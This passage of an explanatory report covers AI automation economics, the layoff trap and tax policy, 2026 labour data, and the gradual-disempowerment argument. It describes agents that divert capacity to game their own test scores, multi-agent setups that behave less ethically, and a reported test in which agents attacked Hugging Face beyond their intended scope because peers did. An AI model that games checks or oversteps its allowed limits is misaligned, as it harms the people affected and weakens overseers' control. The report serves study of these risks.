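Compared with no automation, each firm's daily profit rises by (s − ℓ)α − kα²/2 for every job it started with. The gain is $6.13 at 35% automation but only $2.21 at 63%. Workers' total income falls by 25% at the lower rate and 44% at the higher one.

More competition widens the gap, because each firm bears a smaller share of the sales it destroys:

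| Number of firms | Jobs automated | Profit gain per original job | Fall in workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $6.13 | 25% |
| 2 | 52.5% | $4.59 | 37% |
| 5 | 63% | $2.21 | 44% |
| 10 | 66.5% | $1.16 | 47% |
| Very many | 70% | $0 | 49% |

The usual objection to monopolies, that they restrict output to raise prices, doesn't arise here because the model fixes how much each firm produces.

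### Why foresight doesn't help

Suppose every firm knows all these numbers. This table gives one firm's profit gain per job, depending on what it and its four rivals do:

| | Rivals automate 35% | Rivals automate 63% |
|---|---|---|
| Firm automates 35% | $6.13 | −$1.72 |
| Firm automates 63% | $10.05 | $2.21 |

Automating 63% earns the firm $3.92 more whether its rivals do the same or hold back. Its rivals' layoffs reduce its sales, but it can't prevent that by keeping its own workers. Predicting what rivals will do therefore doesn't help, and neither does a promise to hold back, since every firm would gain by breaking it.

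This case has only one equilibrium, unlike the earlier example of AI sales agents, where a well-timed launch could determine which of two equilibria resulted. There is also no spiral in which falling sales lead firms to automate more, because each firm chooses only once.

### Why a tax works and a basic income doesn't

A policy changes how much firms automate only if it changes what they gain from automating one more job. A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N), or $28, per automated job charges each firm for the sales its rivals lose as a result. Each firm then automates (70 − 28 − 7)/100 = 35% of its jobs.

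A basic income pays everyone the same amount, whether or not they have a job. It increases firms' sales, but automating another job doesn't change the size of that increase, so firms still choose to automate 63% of jobs. A tax on profits doesn't change their choice either, because the automation rate that maximises a firm's profit before tax also maximises what remains after the government takes a fixed percentage.

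| Policy | Firms automate | Best for all firms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 35% |
| Basic income | 63% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 63% | 35% |
| Workers receive all profits | 58% | 35% |
| Agreement between four of the five firms | 42% (the fifth: 63%) | 35% |
| Laid-off workers replace 60% of their wages, not 30% | 66% | 50% |
| Tax of $28 per automated job | 35% | 35% |

Retraining or wage insurance narrows the gap mainly by making automation less harmful, rather than by reducing how much firms automate. A basic income would still protect living standards, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas see it as a complement to the tax. But a basic income could also raise profits and attract new firms, which would lead to more automation.

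The tax helps firms only if they get the money back. If the government returns the revenue to them in equal payments, their gain per job rises from $2.21 to $6.13. If it spends the revenue elsewhere, they end up $3.68 worse off than before AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would prefer that the government spend it on displaced workers, who would spend part of it on the firms' product. To collect the tax, the government would have to measure automation inside each firm, and firms might move the work abroad.

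### Testing the assumptions

The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the product. If they spend half, firms automate 58% of jobs instead of 63%, while the best rate for all firms stays at 35%. The gap between the rate firms choose and the best rate shrinks as owners spend more, but it closes only if they spend all of their profits.

Wages are also fixed at first. If automation pushed them down from $100 to $80, AI would save only $50 per job, and the gap between the two rates would shrink from 28 percentage points to 22. But everyone who still had a job would earn 20% less.

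More productive AI widens the gap. Each firm automates more jobs to win customers from its rivals, but no firm gains customers if they all do this.

How quickly people find new work matters most. If laid-off workers soon earned as much as before, η would be 1 and the gap would disappear. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidise automation. The model covers a single period, so η has to summarise what may be years of searching and retraining. Many workers lost income for years after past mass layoffs, which suggests that η is usually below 1.

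Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that studying one sector understates the problem, because laid-off workers also spend less in other sectors. But their model also leaves out the profits that owners spend in other sectors, which would be income for someone else. Adding more sectors could therefore make the problem smaller or larger.

A more serious weakness is that the model measures profits and wages in money, so it leaves out what buyers gain when prices fall. The five firms produce the same amount however many jobs they automate, and the price falls until customers buy all of it. At 63% automation, the price of what one job produces in a day falls by about $22. This hurts the firms, but anyone who still buys the product pays less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that the model omits this benefit when AI raises output, but the basic model omits it too. The claim that workers and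 owners both lose therefore holds for their incomes, but not necessarily for their standard of living.

The incentive to automate too much remains under most of these changes, as long as laid-off workers lose income and owners don't spend all their profits. Its size is unknown, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say it may be too small to detect if people find new work quickly.

### Other reasons to slow automation or speed it up

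Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi (2025) give a reason to slow automation that doesn't depend on lost sales. Suppose a laid-off worker will earn a good wage again in three years but can't borrow against it. That worker values money this year far more than money later. The firm ignores this and compares present and future savings at ordinary interest rates, so it automates too early. This can happen even with a single firm, whereas the layoff trap needs at least two. Easier borrowing or better unemployment insurance would directly reduce the problem Beraja and Zorzi describe.

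*Price of Intelligence* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about taxes. It models a company with a monopoly on AI that can do a job at half the cost of a worker, and calculates what the company would charge in each of 525 US occupations. A company that cared only about profit would at first charge about 32% more than its costs, and this markup would rise to 50% as workers left the occupation and stopped competing with the AI. A company that also valued social welfare would start with a markup of about 15%. Only a company that put great weight on avoiding disruption would charge more than the profit-maximising price, and only in the early years.

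Protecting low-paid workers makes little difference to these prices, partly because many of these workers live with better-paid people. The average US cashier's household is at the 42nd percentile of income.

Lehr and Restrepo oppose taxing AI because a powerful supplier's high price already limits how much AI is used. In the example with five firms, a 32% markup would raise the AI's price from $30 to about $40. This increase would discourage automation about a third as much as the $28 tax, and the money would go to the AI company instead of the government.

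The two papers disagree because Lehr and Restrepo's model has no shortage of demand, while Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's has no powerful AI supplier. Competition between AI companies weakens the case against a tax, and Lehr and Restrepo find that protecting workers then matters more. Restrepo is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

### The Citrini scenario

CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, published on 22 February 2026, presents a much more dramatic version of the argument. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak. In the preface, CitriniResearch calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

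In the scenario, companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on AI. The workers then spend less, which reduces other companies' profits, so those companies replace more workers with AI. The software company ServiceNow, for example, charges for each employee who uses its product. When its customers cut 15% of their staff, they cancel 15% of their licences, and ServiceNow lays off its own workers to pay for AI. Falling demand doesn't slow spending on AI, because AI costs less than the staff it replaces. A company that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI.

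In the scenario, the damage is large because the people losing their jobs earn and spend the most. The top tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending, so a 2% fall in office jobs reduces spending on non-essentials by 3–4%. Savings hide the effect for two or three quarters. After that, the losses spread to business loans and threaten the $13 trillion mortgage market.

CitriniResearch calls this "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake", where "negative" means harmful. The loop is reinforcing, but such loops often fade. Suppose companies cut wages by $100 and the laid-off workers spend $60 less. If companies then cut wages by 50 cents for each dollar of lost sales, the next cuts are $30, $9 and $2.70, and wage cuts total about $143. The cuts would shrink each round unless companies reduced wages by at least $1.67 for every dollar of lost sales. Much of the scenario's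 decline comes instead from AI improving every quarter, which would cause new layoffs even if nobody spent less.

Shares fell sharply after the essay came out. Linas's *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* lists falls of 821 points in the Dow Jones index, nearly 13% for IBM, 9% for the investment firm KKR and 6.6% for DoorDash, a delivery company that the essay singles out. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the week's dip was "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The essay's effect is hard to separate from that of other news, especially for individual companies.

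### The critics' replies

Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days, which *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises. He argues that when AI lowers costs, prices fall or profits rise, so somebody has more to spend. He also argues that companies usually adopt new technology slowly at first. Faster adoption would create a balancing loop that naturally limits automation, because it would raise the price of computing power, and companies would stop replacing people once AI cost more than they did.

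Shearing (2026) made a similar point in *On that AI “doom loop”*, written for the consultancy Capital Economics. If AI agents put travel agencies out of business, the agencies lose income but travellers save money. Shearing did accept that demand and employment could fall if a few technology companies made enormous profits and saved them. Governments could then tax the profits and spend the money, and the pandemic showed that they can act on a large scale.

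Other economists were more dismissive. Daly's *The Convergence Problem* reports that Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's *War of the Worlds* broadcast and that Noah Smith called the scenario "just a scary story".

The critics are right that production creates income, since if AI produces $100 of goods, someone receives $100. But demand can still fall whenever owners spend less of an extra dollar than workers would have, so Flight goes too far when he argues that the scenario requires owners to spend nothing. In the layoff trap, firms still automate too much when owners spend half their profits. Owners can also support demand by investing, and in 2026 AI companies were spending enormous sums on data centres. That support depends on investors' optimism, so it could disappear just as layoffs rose.

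The pessimists also have some historical support. In Britain, output per person grew in the late 18th and early 19th centuries while wages stagnated, a period the historian Robert Allen named Engels' pause. Many workers waited decades to benefit from the growth, although the economy didn't collapse.

The claim that nothing would slow the loop is the weakest part of the scenario. Falling wages would make workers cheaper compared with AI, and governments could replace lost income. But these responses take time, so CitriniResearch is right to worry about delay. Governments also get much of their revenue from taxes on wages, so they would have to change what they tax while spending more.

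### Jobs and spending in late 2026

The layoff figures vary widely from month to month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give.

| Month in 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts blamed on AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
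| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

Employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts from January to November 2026, 160% more than in the same months of 2025, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Yet total announced cuts fell by 41% over the same period (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). In November, consumer-goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, blamed AI for cuts. Some of these plans span several years. Procter & Gamble, for example, expects to shrink its supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030.

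These figures are poor evidence of how many jobs AI has replaced. A company may blame AI for layoffs because that sounds better to investors than weak sales, or it may cut staff to pay for AI that can't yet do their work. The figures also miss companies that stop hiring without announcing anything. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a broader estimate by the bank Goldman Sachs, which in June put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. The article also reports that construction linked to data centres employed 319,000 more people than the industry's usual trend would suggest. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off office workers are likely to take them.

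Hiring has weakened across the economy, but layoffs haven't risen much. Employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, about 1% of the workforce, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In early November, the four-week average of new unemployment claims was 195,000, the lowest on record. The economy lost 6,000 jobs in November, though forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, but only because people left the labour force (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation, so AI isn't the only plausible cause.

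The clearest signs of AI's effect are among young workers. In August 2026, Stanford researchers found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been (Faisal, 2026, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*). A Stanford study a year earlier had estimated a relative decline of 13% by comparing young workers in more and less exposed jobs at the same companies, which rules out explanations that affect a whole company equally. But entry-level hiring could have fallen even if AI replaced nobody, because technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and employers now find it harder to judge newcomers from their applications.

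Hourly wages rose by 3% in the year to November while prices rose by 3.7%, so the average worker could buy slightly less. Real wages also fall in the Citrini scenario, but its collapse in demand should push prices down, which doesn't fit inflation of 3.7%.

AI layoffs are still too few to visibly affect total consumer spending. Employers have blamed AI for about 214,000 job cuts since 2023. Even if each of those workers had earned $100,000, never found another job and cut their spending by the full amount, the loss would be about $21 billion a year, or about 0.1% of the more than $20 trillion Americans spend annually. US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, although part of that money goes to foreign chipmakers. So far, AI has probably added more to demand than it has taken away.

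A recession could change this quickly. Goldman economist Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers, and he expects most of the layoffs to come during downturns (Lichtenberg, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026). Routine office and factory jobs disappeared this way, falling in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and never recovering. If AI layoffs follow the same pattern, workers will lose their jobs when few companies are hiring. People who lose jobs exposed to AI already take about five weeks longer to find work, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If a recession cut the share of lost wages that workers could replace from 30% to 10%, each automated job in the five-firm example would cost the firms $45 in sales instead of $35.

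## Whether many shifts could add up to a loss of human control

People who lose their jobs to AI lose their wages and the ability to put pressure on an employer by going on strike. A government that collects less tax from them also has less reason to keep them productive. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that such losses could add up until people no longer control the economy, culture or the state, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

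### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people fairly well today, partly because they depend on people to operate. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do so without trying, as when shops sell coffee because people with wages want it. Governments depend on people too, since they can't suppress a protest if their soldiers refuse to shoot. On 22 December 1989, Romania's army sided with the protesters, and the president fled the same day.

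Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy or a state work without it. Workers have received about 60% of US output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If AI did most of the work, most of the income would go to its owners, or to AI systems that spent it themselves. Ordinary consumers would then have less influence over what the economy produces.

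Governments could come to need people less in a similar way. Suppose that of every $100 a government collects in tax, $80 comes from people's earnings and $20 from AI companies. Good schools cost $5, and without them people would earn 10% less. Closing the schools would save the government $5 but cost it $8 in tax. If $20 came from people's earnings and $80 from AI companies, closing them would save $5 and cost only $2. Voters might still demand schools, but the government would no longer have a financial reason to fund them.

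Oil-rich states are the closest real example, because they can pay for an army and reward loyal supporters without taxing most citizens. The evidence on them is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over much longer periods and found that oil revenue didn't generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of money.

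Culture depends on people too, because a belief that ruined every community that held it would have died out with them. AI systems can now help spread ideas whether or not they benefit anyone. An early case is Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its replies, journalists wrote about them, and this text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then make another company's model behave like Sydney. The persona did little harm, but it spread partly because language models reproduce it easily.

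### How one loss could lead to another

These institutions may fail to correct each other. If automation cut wages, for example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then have less influence over the state. A household that earns $50,000 and pays $10,000 in tax can threaten to stop working or move abroad. A household that receives $40,000 from the government has the same amount to spend, but its vote is almost the only thing it can withhold.

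Influence can also be harmful. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape laws and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies could likewise use their profits to lobby for rules that let them automate more, which would raise their profits further.

The links in this argument have very different amounts of support:

| Link | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions respond to the people they depend on | Histories of taxation and military service; conflicting studies of oil states | Moderate |
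| AI reduces the need for people | Weaker hiring of young workers, but few layoffs | Early signs in some jobs |
| AI follows harmful incentives more effectively | Chatbots that flatter users for approval; pricing agents that keep prices high | Good, mostly from experiments |
| Companies turn wealth into political influence | The tobacco and oil industries | Strong, but not specific to AI |
| Losses reinforce one another until people can't recover | No direct evidence | Conjecture |

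The conclusion that many shifts could add up to a loss of human control depends on losses of influence in one area also weakening people's influence in others. Otherwise, people could use the influence they still had elsewhere to win back what they had lost.

### Companies that no longer need people

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes how humans might lose control of an economy. It sorts AI risks by who causes the harm, whether they act together and whether they intend it. In one category, no single person or company is mainly responsible.

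A fictional "production web" illustrates how many shifts could add up to a loss of human control. In this scenario, companies first buy software that helps managers, then let it run whole departments because it is faster and cheaper. Firms that keep human managers lose business to those that don't. Automated companies also prefer to trade with each other, since they can close a deal without waiting for a person. Eventually mining, construction, freight and manufacturing companies supply one another with everything they need. They no longer depend on human workers or customers, so they have no commercial reason to protect people's water, air or farmland.

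Every company in the story does what its market rewards, so repairing one faulty system wouldn't help. In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe called such dangers structural, to distinguish them from accidents and deliberate misuse. In one of their examples, AI makes a country's nuclear missiles easier to find, and that country might then feel pressure to launch them early in a crisis, even if all the software worked correctly.

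Critch and Russell suggest that people could find it hard to switch the production web off. They compare it to the oil industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down. They also mention ants that feed on acacia trees and lose the ability to digest anything else.

The competitive pressure in the story is realistic, but the closed loop remains speculative. Data centres still need construction workers, and factories need people to install and repair machines. Shareholders would also have a legal right to the profits and could replace the directors, so the story depends on them no longer understanding their companies well enough to use those rights.

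### When wages keep AI on task

Market pressure can also restrain AI. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert some of their computing capacity to a task that only improves the agents' own scores. For instance, an agent might work on passing a test without writing the software the test is meant to check. The owner knows what the agent values but can't control how it uses the capacity.

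An agent with capacity A diverts the amount b that maximises

m × Π(A − b) + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀)

Π is the firm's profit from the remaining capacity, and m is the share of that profit the firm expects to keep. The second term is the agent's private score. The agent cares more about this score when ψ is larger, and b₀ sets how quickly the reward for diverting more falls.

Firms need both labour and AI, so when agents throughout the economy divert more AI capacity from useful work, firms have less use for workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining capacity more profitable, and since agents also value profit, they have more reason to return to useful work. In Pinter's main example, halving the useful capacity lowers output and wages by 13% but makes an extra unit of useful capacity 74% more valuable, compared with 59% if wages stayed the same. This is a balancing loop, but part of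 the correction comes from lower pay for workers.

A reinforcing loop works against it. Pinter assumes that diversion raises the chance of a common loss, such as an attack or failure that spreads between firms. The loss destroys part of everyone's income but leaves the agents' scores unchanged, so a higher risk makes useful work less attractive. In the example, which assumes that a common loss destroys 99% of output, the two loops produce three equilibria:

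| Capacity diverted | Chance of a common loss | Output before any loss, compared with no diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99% |
| 35% | 83% | 92% |
| 87% | 99% | 66% |

The middle row is a tipping point. If agents expect less diversion than this, the economy moves towards 3% diversion, and if they expect more, it moves towards 87%.

To find more realistic numbers, Pinter asked four language models for plausible values. Their 12 central answers all gave a single equilibrium, with 1–7% of capacity diverted and a 0.1–1.3% chance of a common loss. But two of the 36 scenarios they proposed implied chances of 68% and 83%. Guesses by language models are weak evidence, and nobody has yet estimated these values from data on real firms.

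More competition between AI suppliers has opposing effects in the model. A supplier that controls agents at many firms would take the common risk more seriously, because its own customers would bear more of the loss. But it would also consider that diversion lowers those customers' wage bills, which makes diversion more attractive. Better checks on agents have the side effect of raising wages, because they increase useful production. Pinter finds that firms can avoid this problem by moving a little spending from AI capacity to checks.

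The model's results on automation are the most relevant to human control. When the share of tasks that need people falls from 65% to 55%, with AI capacity unchanged, the share of capacity that agents divert falls from 11.4% to 6.6%. Output rises by 5%, but wages fall by 11%. Markets could therefore keep AI working for firms' owners while workers lose income and influence. The model can't be used to tell whether the owners would lose control too, because it assumes that people receive all wages and profits.

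### Would slow adoption leave enough time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this whole account in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society over decades while people stayed in control. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned buildings and jobs around the motors. Similarly, 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but its use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

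Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to keep people in control because poorly supervised AI makes expensive mistakes. They point to self-driving cars, where cautious Waymo did better than Cruise and Uber, which had worse safety records. In their account, more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and checking the results. They accept that AI could increase inequality, concentrate power and weaken democracy, but they think such harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

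Slow adoption only partly answers an argument about gradual change, because it gives people more time to react but also makes each step easier to accept. The deeper disagreement is about whether human supervision will remain worth its cost to companies. Narayanan and Kapoor say that when a person has to approve every decision, often either the person stops checking properly or a less careful competitor wins. They favour audits, monitoring and automatic limits instead. If AI eventually does those jobs better than people, companies will lose their commercial reason to employ human supervisors.

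Some of the essay's predictions already look doubtful. It predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. On questions from May to August 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus found the ten best bots statistically tied with ten professional forecasters. Adoption has been slower, as the essay predicted. Gallup found that 16% of US employees used AI at work every day in the third quarter of 2026.

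In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) has since qualified the framework, saying it holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, breaks the pattern. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take that possibility seriously and plan to measure it. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers that AI agents had written on open-ended questions. Kapoor and colleagues still expect organisations to change more slowly than AI does, but they also want institutions to reform.

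Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, agrees that institutions stand between AI and its effects. But institutions also adapt to what AI makes cheap or profitable, so they aren't a fixed barrier. Employers who started screening applications with AI are one example.

Bureaucracies may be harder to automate than Kulveit and colleagues assume. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) doubt that even human-level AI would make a "truly post-human bureaucracy" possible. If they are right, governments will still need officials who can object to an order or leak it.

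### Would AI advisers help people keep power?

If AI systems faithfully served their users, people could ask them how to avoid losing control. An AI adviser might warn a worker years in advance that their job would disappear, explain a complicated law or find other voters with the same interests. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates to represent people in decisions made too fast for them to keep up with.

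People can't always act on good advice. In the layoff trap, every firm can foresee the lost sales but still gains by automating, so a faithful adviser would tell it to go ahead. Companies and governments would also have advisers, probably better ones, that would serve them just as faithfully.

Groups of well-behaved AI systems can also behave worse than their members do alone. Großmann describes an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its AI should behave. Organisations of several such agents met business goals better than single agents did, but scored worse on ethics. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because its peers were doing it.

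Advisers would help most with problems that need a collective decision. For example, they could help voters understand and pass a tax on automation. That works only while votes still determine what governments do, so the objection is much stronger early in the process than later.

### Data centres and electricity bills

Perhaps voters will react long before it is too late to prevent a loss of control. The United States is a test case, since a balancing loop is already visible there. AI companies build data centres, electricity bills rise, residents blame the data centres, and politicians promise to restrain them.

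Average household electricity prices in the US rose by roughly 30% between 2020 and 2025, somewhat faster than prices in general, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Repairs to ageing power lines, wildfires and the price of natural gas contributed more to the rise than data centres did. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle compared US states from 2019 to 2024 and found that prices tended to rise less where electricity use grew faster, because utilities could spread the fixed cost of the grid over more sales.

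Data centres have a much larger effect where power is scarce. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people from New Jersey to Chicago, holds auctions to pay power plants for being available in future years. Its independent watchdog, Monitoring Analytics, calculated what three auctions between July 2024 and December 2025 would have cost without existing and planned data centres. It attributed $23.1 billion of the $47.2 billion total, or 49%, to the data centres. That is about $115 per person in the region for each of the three years the auctions cover, although businesses, including the data centres, pay part of it.

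Opposition to data centers has grown quickly. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local protests, counted $98 billion in projects that opponents had blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Many of these projects were only delayed, and developers can move others to places with less opposition. In November 2025, after a series of electricity price increases, Georgia voters replaced two members of the commission that regulates those prices.

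AI then became an issue in the national elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. The law firm WilmerHale reported that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills they blamed on data centres. But the news site Transformer judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, which is evidence, from one election at least, against the idea that wealth brings political influence.

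### What has become law

The laws that have passed mostly concern who pays for electricity. Oregon's 2025 law requires regulators to charge large data centres for the costs they cause, so that households don't pay those costs. A Texas law from the same year lets the grid operator cut power to large new users in an emergency.

California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't limit how capable their systems can be. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. The new Congress takes office in January 2027, and President Trump could veto whatever it passes.

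Higher electricity prices would barely slow AI companies down. Suppose a data centre and its chips cost $50 billion, last five years and use one gigawatt. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about $700 million a year, compared with $10 billion a year for the data centre and chips. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by less than 7%. Refusing planning permission or a grid connection has more effect, because a two-year delay can make expensive chips outdated before anyone uses them.

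So far, the political response has influenced where companies build and who pays, but done little to change what they develop. It shows that voters notice a harm that raises their monthly bills. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about nuclear power, which met fierce resistance because people feared accidents near their homes. Voters may be less likely to notice a slow loss of influence over companies or laws, because it doesn't raise their bills or threaten a particular place. The response also relied on elections and planning rules that still work, so it isn't evidence of what would happen if those had weakened.

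### What would make a shift permanent

Countries have recovered from dictatorship and economic collapse, partly because their rulers still needed people to work, pay taxes and follow orders. To make a loss of control permanent, AI would have to replace people in several of these roles at once. Armies and police forces would have to operate without relying on people who could refuse orders, as Romania's soldiers did. Factories and power stations would have to run and repair themselves. People would also have to depend on these systems so heavily that switching them off would cause famine or a breakdown in medical care. No country meets all these conditions today.

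Competition could keep people from reversing these shifts even while they were still able to. If one country limited AI and its rivals did not, it might fall behind economically or militarily. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to be mostly temporary unless countries agree on them.

Common economic statistics could reveal a loss of human control too late. In a simulation that Kulveit and colleagues adapted from economists' work, wages rise during the early stages of automation, then collapse before machines can do every job. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from that of labour and other capital. They also propose tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision and how many major company decisions AI systems make. None of these measures has an obvious danger level. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post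 on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that people may already be worse at noticing and correcting such problems than the argument for gradual disempowerment assumes.

Dependence is easier to test directly. A hospital or tax office could switch off its AI for a day each year and record how much of the work its staff could still do. Governments could also publish the share of their revenue that comes from people's earnings. US personal income and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of federal revenue in 2024, so the government still depends heavily on people, although some of that money came from taxes on investment income.

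Political influence is harder to measure, but researchers could track how often governments adopt policies that most voters want and AI companies oppose. An early case is whether Oregon and Texas keep their rules for data centres when a developer threatens to build elsewhere. If they do, voters there still have some control.
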